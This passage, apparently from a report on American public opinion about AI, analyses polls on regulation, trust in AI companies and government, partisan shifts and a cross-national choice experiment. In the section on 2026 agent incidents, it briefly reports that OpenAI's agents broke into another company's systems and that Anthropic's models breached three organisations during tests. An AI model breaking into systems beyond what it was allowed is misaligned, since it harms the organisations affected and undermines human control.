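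That resembles the pattern in the Annenberg survey but only weakly supports it. The analysis was exploratory, and each person saw only half of the statements about governance, so each result rests on roughly 360 answers, too few to detect a modest link reliably. A ban on AI that can feel is also an unusual restriction. Frequent users were more likely to think such systems should have legal protection from harm, so some may have opposed a ban out of sympathy for the AI. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a ban on more powerful AI in general.

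### Why young people use AI more and trust it less

Adults under 30 are more pessimistic than those aged 65 and over, even though they use AI more and heavier users are less pessimistic. In Annenberg's summer wave, 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, 48% were light users and 37% were heavy users. Among those 65 and over, the shares were 34%, 45% and 21%.

If use were all that mattered, each age group's pessimism would follow from its mix of users. Multiplying the differences in that mix by the share of each use group that expects harm gives the predicted gap between young and old:

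(0.15 − 0.34) × 54 + (0.48 − 0.45) × 40 + (0.37 − 0.21) × 29 ≈ −4

Going by AI use alone, young adults should have been about 4 points less likely than the oldest group to expect harm, but they were 17 points more likely. If use goes with the same difference in opinion at every age, the age gap among people who use AI equally often must be around 21 points.

The differences by age and by AI use each make the other look smaller. In a simple breakdown by age, young people's heavy use of AI lowers their pessimism. In a simple breakdown by use, non-users look less pessimistic than they would if they were as young as the heavy users, because they include many older people, who are less pessimistic for other reasons. If the sample's age structure resembles the country's, adjusting for age would widen the 25-point gap between heavy users and non-users to about 28 points.

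The survey is too small for a table of opinion by both age and AI use, which would show this directly. At most about 30 of its 213 respondents under 30 were non-users, and a percentage based on 30 people has a margin of error of more than 20 points. A regression on the whole sample would avoid this problem.

In a 2025 Civiqs survey, 68% of people aged 18–34 had used a chatbot, compared with 28% of those 65 and over. However, 54% of the younger group and 49% of the older group did not trust AI to be helpful.

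Young people must have reasons to use AI other than thinking well of it. Pressure from employers is probably not the main one, since Quinnipiac found that only 21% of employed Gen Z adults used AI in their jobs, compared with 37% of Millennials and 39% of Generation X. A student whose classmates all write their essays with a chatbot may feel she has to do the same, and may think worse of AI because of it. Frequent use by people like her doesn't show approval, so we can't infer from young people's habits that they will resist regulation.

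### People with and without degrees

College graduates are more likely than other Americans to want more regulation of AI, but less likely to expect it to do more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 80% of people with a four-year degree and 71% of people without one said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 51% of graduates and 58% of others expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. Quinnipiac doesn't publish the number of graduates it interviewed, but for any plausible number, the margins of error on these differences are about 6 points for regulation and 7 for harm, so the difference on regulation is clear and the one on harm is borderline.

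The pace of AI had surprised 53% of graduates and 50% of others. This does not show whether graduates are more likely to want a slowdown.

The AI Policy Institute's June survey of likely voters, with 320 graduates and 687 others, shows which restrictions each group prefers.

| Position supported | Graduates (%) | Others (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 64 | 49 | 15 |
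| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | 83 | 74 | 9 |
| Required rather than voluntary safety review | 67 | 63 | 4 |
| Congress should address a serious risk of losing control of AI | 86 | 82 | 4 |
| Temporary ban rather than no regulation | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Temporary ban rather than guardrails | 13 | 25 | −12 |

The margins of error on these differences are about 6 to 9 points. Graduates were clearly more supportive of testing, guardrails and international standards. But voters without a degree were almost twice as likely as graduates to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to guardrails, so neither group can be described simply as more in favour of restricting AI.

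People without degrees were also more often unsure, which makes some of the differences look larger. Among voters with an opinion on the testing bill, 90% of graduates and 81% of others supported it, a gap of 9 points, compared with 14 when unsure voters are included. The difference over the ban remains, with 15% of graduates and 29% of others choosing it over guardrails.

Voters without degrees may be more doubtful that guardrails would work, but the Institute didn't ask people the reasons for their choices. Party doesn't explain graduates' support for safety tests well, because Democrats and Republicans backed the bill equally, at 72%.

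### The same risk, more benefit

Americans with different levels of education see AI as about equally risky, but those with more education expect somewhat more benefit from it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. Forty-eight percent of people with a high school education or less rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, as did 49% of those with some college and 48% of those with a four-year degree. The shares who rated its benefits to society in the top two categories were 21%, 26% and 28%, respectively.

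Civiqs, using different questions, also found that distrust of AI's safety varied little by education, while trust in its helpfulness rose with education. The share who did not trust AI to be safe was 65% among people without a college degree and 64% among both college graduates and people with postgraduate degrees. The share who trusted AI to be helpful was 31% among people without a college degree, 35% among college graduates and 39% among people with postgraduate degrees.

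This explains the apparent conflict in the Quinnipiac results. Respondents had to weigh good against harm, so graduates can see as much danger as everyone else and still be less likely to answer "more harm", because they expect more good. Their support for regulation needn't be lower, since a useful technology can also be dangerous. Heavy users seem to reason similarly about jobs and privacy.

### Education, income and occupation

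Americans with degrees tend to earn more, work in offices and use AI at work, and any of these could explain the differences by education. Quinnipiac's breakdowns help a little to separate these factors. In the table, "use at work" is the share of employed people who use AI to help them do their job.

| Group, March 2026 | More harm than good in daily life (%) | Government not doing enough to regulate (%) | Use AI at work (%) |
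|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree | 51 | 80 | 50 |
| No four-year degree | 58 | 71 | 22 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 60 | 74 | 11 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 55 | 74 | 27 |
| $100,000–200,000 | 55 | 77 | 41 |
| Over $200,000 | 41 | 75 | 62 |
| White-collar workers | 50 | – | 49 |
| Blue-collar workers | 59 | – | 18 |

Expected harm from AI falls more with income than with education. Support for more regulation barely changes with income, so higher income is unlikely to be why graduates want more regulation.

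Use at work could explain much of the difference in expected harm between graduates and others. About 34% of all graduates use AI in a job (68% are employed, and half of those use it), compared with 13% of people without a degree. If using AI at work made people 25 points less likely to expect harm (again using Annenberg's largest gap), this 21-point difference in use would account for about 5 points of the 7-point difference in expected harm. Use cannot explain the difference over regulation, because heavy users are, if anything, *less* likely than non-users to want more regulation. Support for regulation seems to rise with education and fall with use, so graduates who rarely use AI may be among its strongest supporters. None of these polls gives separate results for that group.

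Higher-income voters are also more likely to view AI favourably. In an April Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters. Sixty percent of women without a degree viewed it unfavourably, compared with 54% of all voters, but the lack of a degree may have contributed little to this difference, since women are more negative about AI than men in other polls.

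White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (71% and 73%). White-collar workers were less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but more likely to worry that it would make their own job obsolete (32% compared with 22%). Half of them already use AI in their work, so they may have a clearer idea of which of their tasks it can do.

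### Knowledge of AI

People who say they know a lot about AI are more concerned about it but no more likely to expect harm. When Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life, 54% of those who said they knew a lot expected more harm than good, compared with 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The shares expecting more good than harm were 40% and 22%. Knowing about AI apparently gives people more reasons for both concern and optimism.

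Self-reported knowledge of AI is a poor measure of actual knowledge. In the same poll, 64% of Gen Z adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount, compared with 29% of Baby Boomers. Some of that difference must be real, because young people use AI much more, but some may reflect greater confidence. Graduates were also more likely than people without a degree to claim this much knowledge (55% compared with 39%), so it is hard to tell whether a given opinion is associated with knowledge or with education.

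A quiz would measure knowledge of AI better than self-assessment. Eom and colleagues came close to giving one when they asked people to judge statements about AI's reliability. About 74% knew that an AI can be wrong even when it gives a definite answer, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. But the researchers don't report whether people who answered correctly saw more risk in AI than those who answered incorrectly. A regression can separate the associations of overlapping traits. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one covering seven countries and found that education, income and knowledge of AI were each associated with more support for regulation, while occupation was not.

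## How far people trust AI companies and governments

Most Americans doubt both AI companies and the government's ability to regulate AI. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The party with more confidence in the government in 2024 had less than the other in 2026. The share of adults with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years, because Democrats' confidence fell about as much as Republicans' rose.

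### How Democrats became the greater sceptics

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 (%) | 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
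| Government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54 | 74 | +20 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59 | 65 | +6 |

If Pew interviewed about 2,500 people per party in each survey, the margin of error on each change is 3 or 4 points, so none of the changes is likely to be due to chance.

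Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to lack confidence in government when the other party held the White House. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. Under the other party's president, 70% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked confidence, an average of 72%. Under their own party's president, the figures were 61% and 54%, an average of 57.5%, which is 14.5 points lower. Averaged over the two years, the parties hardly differ (65.5% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats).

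We would expect this pattern if people answered with the president in mind, but two readings aren't enough to prove that they did. Democrats may be reacting specifically to Trump's opposition to AI regulation, and might have kept more of their confidence under a Republican who favoured regulation. Control of Congress had also changed, from being split between the parties in 2024 to Republican in both chambers by February 2026.

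Pew's question about companies offers a rough check, because an election doesn't change who runs them. Republicans were initially more sceptical of the companies by 1 point, and Democrats were later more sceptical by 12. That is a swing of 13 points, compared with 29 on government. If the parties have diverged on AI in general, the presidency could explain only about 16 points of the swing on government. If Democrats turned against the companies because Trump had embraced them, the presidency could explain all 29.

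Fathom's survey *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found the same partisan order, with 50% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats trusting federal agencies to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails. Independents trusted the agencies least, at 33%. They were also the least trusting of AI companies and outside experts, so they may trust institutions less in general.

Democrats seem to doubt the present administration more than federal regulation itself. In the spring wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation, compared with 47% of Republicans. If 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government at about the same time, then at least 31% of all Democrats wanted it to lead without expecting it to regulate well.

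But most of the distrust can't be explained by who is president, because a majority of each party lacked confidence even when its own president was in office. Fathom also held four focus groups with California and Ohio voters in August 2025, and some participants raised complaints that a change of president wouldn't remove. They doubted that the government understood AI or could keep up with it. One California Democrat said "Our legislators aren't AI experts", and an Ohio independent called the federal government "very slow".

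Pew could help separate the effect of the presidency from that of control of Congress by repeating its question when different parties hold the two. If Democrats' confidence were still low under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, that would suggest the presidency explains it better than control of Washington in general.

### Trust in companies, from 12% to 50%

Two US surveys from the second half of 2025 found very different levels of trust in AI companies. Fathom asked 2,036 people how much they trusted technology companies developing AI "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails", and 50% trusted them a lot or some. In a November survey of 2,257 likely voters, reported in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 12% trusted the companies "to adequately prioritize safety" (8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans), 70% distrusted them and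 19% were not sure.

The answer options could explain much of the gap between the two polls. Fathom's 50% combines the 20% of people who trusted the companies "a lot" with the 30% who trusted them "some". Demand Progress didn't offer an option like "some". If everyone who chose "some" in Fathom's poll had chosen "distrust" instead, Fathom would have found 20% trusting the companies, 72% distrusting them and 8% unsure, which is not far from Demand Progress's result.

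The answer options can't fully explain the difference, though. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University also let people choose "some", and found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. The 24% with at least some trust is less than half of Fathom's figure. This may be because people trust executives less than firms, or because trust fell in the year between the polls.

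Fathom's respondents also seem to have been unusually favorable toward AI. Slightly more of them felt excited about it (36%) than concerned (33%), whereas half of the adults in Pew's June 2025 survey were more concerned than excited. The two questions differ, but a sample more favorable toward AI would help explain why trust was so high.

Respondents may also have had different things in mind. Someone can believe that AI companies are able to build guardrails, because they know their own systems best, but doubt that they will put safety ahead of profit. In Fathom's focus groups, an independent from Ohio said "money is a huge driving force" for the people running these companies.

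In a third survey from the same period, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). The survey covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over, drawn from YouGov's panel in November and December 2025.

| Survey | Whom | To do what | Trust (%) | Do not trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | technology companies developing AI | ensure proper guardrails | 50 | 42 |
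| Demand Progress, November 2025 | technology companies developing AI | adequately prioritise safety | 12 | 70 |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | AI companies | make decisions about AI | 15 | – |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | American companies | develop and use AI responsibly | – | 59 |
| Gallup, 2026 | businesses | use AI responsibly | 27 | – |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | leaders of AI companies | – | 24 | 74 |

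The sponsors' interests don't predict these results well. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes Demand Progress's campaign against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. Distrust of AI companies helps that campaign. But Anthropic, an AI company, would benefit from a high trust figure, and its figure was almost as low as Demand Progress's. Fathom promotes independent organisations that would verify AI systems, a proposal that would look more necessary if people distrusted the companies, yet it reported the highest trust. The question wording and the sample probably matter more than who paid for the poll.

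Probably about a quarter of people have at least some trust in AI companies, and far fewer trust them without reservation. Fathom's estimate that 50% have at least some trust is the outlier.

Some people who don't express trust are neutral rather than distrustful. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest. About 29% agreed, 42% disagreed and 30% chose "neither agree nor disagree". In Demand Progress's survey, many in that last group would have had to pick a side or say they weren't sure.

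Republicans trust the companies more than Democrats do in every survey that reports both. In Gallup's series on businesses in general, Republicans were the most trusting political group in 2026, although their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year. Trust among all adults fell from 31% to 27% but remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell most among adults under 30, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

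Republicans' greater trust has limits. In the Demand Progress survey, 58% of Republicans distrusted the companies on safety, but 74% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. At least 16% of Republicans therefore objected to the companies' influence without saying they distrusted them on safety.

Anthropic found that people who use AI every day for both work and personal life, about 6% of Americans, trusted AI companies more than the general public did but supported government involvement about as much. They also trusted every other institution in the survey more, so their trust in AI companies may come from being more trusting in general rather than from their experience with AI.

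### Companies or government

Surveys disagree on whether Americans trust AI companies more than the government, but three found that they do. In Pew's survey, fewer people lacked confidence in the companies (59%) than in the government (67%). Fathom's respondents also preferred the companies (50%) to federal agencies (42%) and elected officials in Washington (35%). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust (trust minus distrust) to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14, better than news organisations (−22), social media (−23) or the federal government.

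Anthropic found the reverse, with 20% trusting the federal government to make decisions about AI and 15% trusting AI companies. The results may differ because Pew and Morning Consult asked whether companies would behave responsibly with their own technology, while Anthropic asked who should be trusted with decisions that affect everyone. People could reasonably think a company is more competent than the government and still not want it to make those decisions.

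Levels of confidence in government depend on the survey too. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study that put American confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI at 49%. In Pew's survey a year later, at most 38% of respondents had more than a little confidence. Fathom found no real change in trust in federal agencies between 2024 and 2025, even though the presidency changed hands. A rise among Republicans and a fall among Democrats could have cancelled out, so this finding isn't evidence against the party reversal.

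### Whom people would put in charge

When pollsters offer a list of possible AI regulators, none has majority support, and the industry can rank first or close to last. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose one overseer for AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which Americans picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. The table shows these choices alongside the trust ratings from Fathom and Anthropic.

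| | Fox News: pick one (%) | Navigator Research: pick three (%) | Fathom: trust on guardrails (%) | Anthropic: trust to make decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | – | 48 | 56 | 43 |
| AI companies or the technology industry | 28 | 21 | 50 | 15 |
| Federal government | Congress 24, president 11 | new agency 33 | agencies 42 | 20 |
| State government | 26 | – | 44 | 19 |
| International bodies | – | 21 | – | 20 |

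The industry's first place in the Fox News poll is misleading because the 61 percent of voters who chose some part of government were split between the states, Congress and the president. The top three options were also too close to rank. The industry led the states by only 2 points, and with 1,001 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between two options is about 5 points. About one in ten voters wanted no regulation.

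Far fewer people support self-regulation when the alternative is a specific rule. In Demand Progress's survey, 86% said developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing a model, and 7% said developers should decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough. Many of the people who would choose the industry as overseer evidently expect it to work within standards set by someone else.

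That may help explain an odd result in the Fox News poll, in which women and younger voters favoured both a slower pace and oversight by the industry. Young people are unlikely to have chosen the industry out of great faith in it, since only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in Gallup's 2026 survey. The two preferences may also belong largely to different people. Eight in ten voters wanted careful development and 28% chose the industry, so the overlap could be as small as 8% of all voters. Opinion on who should oversee AI was also so divided that the industry could be a group's most common choice with the support of only about a third of its members.

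Independent experts were the most trusted in all three surveys that included them. They also have the most bipartisan support, with 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusting them in Fathom's survey. But some of this trust must come from how they were described. "Independent" implies that an expert has no stake in the outcome, and Fathom added that its experts included people "from groups representing the public interest", while the other institutions were not described so favorably.

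Trust in experts is also not very strong. In Fathom's survey, 22% of people trusted experts a lot, barely more than the 20% who said the same of technology companies. Republicans trusted the two about equally (56% and 55%). To find out whether people would accept rule by experts, a pollster would have to describe an actual body, including who appoints and pays its members and whether they can stop a company from releasing a model.

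Support for a new agency varies widely with the alternatives offered. A third of Navigator Research's respondents put a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration among their three choices. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support by removing the worry that the other party would run the agency.

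### Washington, the states and the parties

When the choice is only between levels of government, most adults want the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. In Annenberg's spring wave, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Greater trust in the federal government doesn't explain this preference, since Fathom found about equal trust in federal agencies (42%) and state agencies (44%). Perhaps people think that products sold in every state need one set of basic rules, whatever they think of those who would write them.

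A third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure who should lead, many more than were unsure whether the government had done too little. Non-users of AI were unsure most often (42%, compared with 28% of heavy users). Among people who chose, 66% of non-users and 79% of heavy users chose the federal government. Answers differed little by age.

People can want the federal government to lead on AI regulation and still want states to make their own laws. In Demand Progress's survey, 53% of likely voters preferred a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 34% preferred a single national standard. Respondents had already answered questions about a bill to block state AI laws, and some of those questions included arguments against the bill. The questions don't seem to have changed the overall result much, since 52% had said beforehand that states should be allowed to make their own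 AI laws and 35% had said they should not.

The Los Angeles Times story on the September AP-NORC poll reports that about four in ten adults trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two. About half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, while roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. Most adults (67%) disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

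### Trust in named companies

Americans rate some AI companies much better than others. In the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the most visible brands in the United States by reputation, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Pew also found that Democrats became the more sceptical party about AI companies in general over the same two years.

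Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute might have been expected to make Anthropic more popular with Democrats than with Republicans. Harris included Anthropic for the first time in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so it is impossible to tell whether the gap had changed.

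Many people probably hadn't heard of the dispute, or of Anthropic. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of adults had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude. If a company is rated mostly by people who know it, Anthropic's high rank comes from a smaller and probably more enthusiastic group than OpenAI's does.

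Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked people in May whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. A reputation score is also a broad measure, since a customer can admire a company's products without trusting it to keep a dangerous system under control.

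### After the agent incidents and the White House accord

There is no good evidence yet that the agent incidents of 2026 reduced trust in AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, more than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The comparable share in Pew's February survey was 15 points lower, but Pew asked about confidence in the companies rather than their leaders. Demand Progress had already found that 70% distrusted the companies in November 2025, before the incidents. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, so the incidents don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in general.

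The Axios Harris ratings of individual companies also predate the incidents. Harris's next ranking could show whether OpenAI's reputation fell, and whether Anthropic's fell after it disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. According to CNA, the companies agreed, among other things, to work with "independent auditors", but the accord states no consequences for companies that don't comply. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that began the next day, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. The accord evidently didn't satisfy most voters, though some may not have heard of it. Without an earlier poll for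 comparison, it is impossible to say whether it reassured anyone.

A third of Republicans said the administration was not serious enough, far fewer than the 61% who told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The polls covered different populations at different times, but the gap suggests that many Republicans doubt the government's ability more than its intentions.

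Navigator Research's October poll was also taken after the accord. Only 21% of respondents put AI companies among the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, while 48% chose independent experts. The accord's auditors sound more like independent experts than AI companies, but people who trust such experts may not trust auditors who can't penalise the companies they examine. None of these polls included a question about that arrangement.

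## Whether trust predicts support for restrictions

People who trust AI companies are less likely than others to want AI slowed down, but about as likely to say it needs regulation. Trust in government is more weakly linked to both views, and the direction of that link depends on what else a researcher controls for. Most of the evidence comes from a 2023 survey of Americans and a 2025 survey of people in seven countries, which asked rather different questions.

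### Three hypotheses

Distrust of AI companies might increase support for restrictions, because people who expect the companies to put profit before safety have a good reason to want constraints on them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from research on energy policy, where people with less trust in industry were more likely to support limits on fossil fuels.

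Distrust of government might reduce support for rules, because people who expect officials to regulate badly see less benefit in regulation. In the environmental research that Bullock and colleagues review, people who trusted government more were more willing to accept taxes and bans, even burdensome ones.

Alternatively, trust may affect only which regulator people prefer. Someone who trusts neither companies nor government may still think AI is dangerous enough to need rules, and settle for whichever regulator seems less bad. This would fit the review by Dreksler and colleagues, which found general support for regulation and low to moderate trust.

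The effects of the two kinds of distrust could also cancel out. People who distrust the government tend to distrust technology companies as well. If distrust of companies made them more supportive of regulation and distrust of government made them less supportive, their views could end up much the same as those of people who trust both. A regression that includes both kinds of trust can estimate each effect separately.

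### Does AI require regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average was 5.28.

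The table gives the main results of the paper's regression, which held country and all the other characteristics fixed. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in support (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as a high risk | low risk | 0.634 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| High trust in government | low trust | 0.123 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
| High trust in technology firms | low trust | 0.133 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
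| Aged 65 and over | aged 18–34 | 0.601 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| High education | low education | 0.661 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| High income | low income | 0.623 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| High knowledge of AI | low knowledge | 0.257 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| Left-wing | centre | 0.088 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Right-wing | centre | −0.044 | −0.18 to 0.09 |
| Women | men | 0.012 | −0.09 to 0.12 |

Neither trust estimate is distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Each is about 1.6 times its standard error (0.079 for trust in government and 0.080 for trust in technology firms), below the required 1.96. The 95% confidence intervals are still narrow enough to be informative, because even at the top of its interval, either kind of trust would predict support for restrictions less than half as strongly as seeing AI as a high risk does.

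Among people who see the same amount of risk in AI, distrust of technology firms appears to raise support for regulation very little, if at all. The survey estimate is that people with high trust in these firms support regulation more, and the lower end of its range is only −0.02. The result for trust in government is in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a logit model, which estimates whether a person agreed at all (5, 6 or 7) rather than how strongly. People with high trust in technology firms were more likely to agree (coefficient 0.262, standard error 0.116). A link at least this strong would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if there were no real link. Trust in government still shows no clear link (coefficient 0.079, standard error 0.119).

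The logit coefficient of 0.262 is a change in the logarithm of the odds. If 70% of people with low trust in technology firms agreed that AI requires regulation, their odds of agreeing would be 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by e^0.262, which is 1.30, gives odds of 3.03 for people with high trust, or a share of 75%. Given the coefficient's margin of error, that share could be from 71% to 79%.

The two models can differ because they use the scale differently. The logit model distinguishes a 4 from a 5 but treats a 5 and a 7 as the same. People who trust technology firms may be more likely to agree that AI needs regulation without agreeing especially strongly. Some respondents may also favour the high end of any scale, which would create a small positive link between trust and support for regulation even if the two were unrelated. The logit result is weak evidence that trust in firms raises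 support, but it is further evidence against trust lowering it.

The significance stars in the paper's table are misleading here. The estimate of 0.133 has one star, which the key defines as significant at the 5% level, but its standard error makes it significant only at the 10% level. Other stars in the table fit the same looser standard. The paper's text correctly reports trust in technology firms as not significant.

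Only about 245 people in the British, Indian and South African samples had a low level of education, and the weights count some of them more than sixteen times to match the population. Weights this uneven make the whole sample only about as precise as a random sample of 4,400 people, by the approximation CBS uses for its polls. The standard errors allow for this, but the estimate for education still depends heavily on those 245 people. The study repeats the analysis of its choice experiment without weights, but not this regression.

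Some of the other estimates don't fit well with American polls. Young Americans are about as likely as older ones to say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and support for more regulation barely rises with income. Those polls asked about the government's record, whereas this survey asked whether AI needs any regulation and covered six countries besides the United States. Together, the characteristics in the table account for only 15% of the variation in answers, so people who match on all of them can still disagree a great deal.

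Oddly, people who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation 0.212 points less than people who saw it as an opportunity. Perhaps some of them chose the middle option whatever the question, since about 39% of the sample failed an attention check that told them which two answers to select. The gap is much larger in the logit model, which counts a middle answer on regulation as a lack of support, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

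### How to read a choice experiment

To find out what people want the rules to do and who they think should write them, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- its regulator, which was either government authorities or technology firms
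- its level, which was either national or international

The survey software assigned the features at random. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

Because the features were assigned at random, proposals aimed at safety did not differ systematically from the others in their regulator or level, so if people chose them more often, the purpose must be the reason. Respondents always chose between two proposals, so proposals with a feature that made no difference would be chosen 50% of the time. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point preference for safety.

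That figure understates how lopsided opinion was when safety and innovation competed directly. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so it could not decide the choice. Safety proposals necessarily won half of the time in those pairs. If s is the share they won in the rest, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × s ≈ 56.3%

which gives an s of about 61%. When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, people chose safety by roughly 61% to 39%, averaged over the other features.

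Respondents preferred government to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by only 3 points each. They preferred government by about 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. They preferred safety by 12 to 14 points in all three areas.

The preference for government as regulator also depended on how many choices people had already made. Compared with the first group of three choices, it was 4 points stronger in the second group and 3 points stronger in the third. The average over all three groups was 3 points, so the preference in the first must have been less than 1 point, meaning that people with little practice at the task were close to indifferent between government and firms. They may have developed a view as they thought about policing or warfare, or they may have wanted their later answers to look consistent. The preference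 for safety did not change clearly with practice.

Respondents also favored the proposal shown first, choosing it 55.8% of the time. This bias is as strong as the preference for safety, but it does not distort the results because each feature was equally likely to appear in either position.

Respondents could not choose to have no regulation, so the experiment can show what kind of rules they prefer, but not whether trust makes them want rules at all. Their ratings give some indication of overall support. Even the least popular combination, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

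### Trust and the choice of regulator

Trust did correlate with whom people wanted in charge. People who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government regulators over technology firms. Those who trusted technology firms more still preferred government regulators, but only slightly.

The difference associated with trust in firms can't be very large. If the more and less trusting groups were equal in size, their preferences for government averaged about 3 points. The more trusting group's preference was above zero, so the less trusting group's was below 6. The gap was therefore less than 6 points, which is about half the size of the preference for safety over innovation.

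The experiment did not assign trust at random, so these comparisons lack its main strength. People who trust their government may also be older, richer or more common in some countries than in others. The survey also asked about trust after the nine choices, when respondents had just spent several minutes comparing governments with technology firms. Someone who had repeatedly chosen government may have been readier to express confidence in it. Lundgren and Tallberg call the trust comparisons exploratory and warn that they made many.

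People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety as the goal of regulation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less on who should regulate. Together with the regression, this suggests that perceived risk affects whether people want rules and what they want the rules to achieve, while trust affects who they think should write them. This is the best support so far for the idea that trust matters only for the choice of regulator, at least when people are asked a question as mild as whether AI requires regulation.

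The about 3,300 people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, such as which of four companies develops it, also preferred government to firms more strongly than other respondents did. Their preference for safety was about the same.

Political ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. The researchers expected people on the left to be keener on government regulators, but found only limited support for this. Their measure of ideology covered income equality, ownership of industry and responsibility for people's welfare. It is somewhat surprising that views on state ownership of business had so little bearing on views about government regulation of AI.

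The largest differences were between what the study calls elites and non-elites. The 1,632 elites had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, and the 6,446 non-elites had none of these. Elites had a preference for safety that was 8.5 points weaker and a preference for government over firms that was 8.6 points stronger. Social position therefore seems to matter more than trust in technology firms for the choice of regulator.

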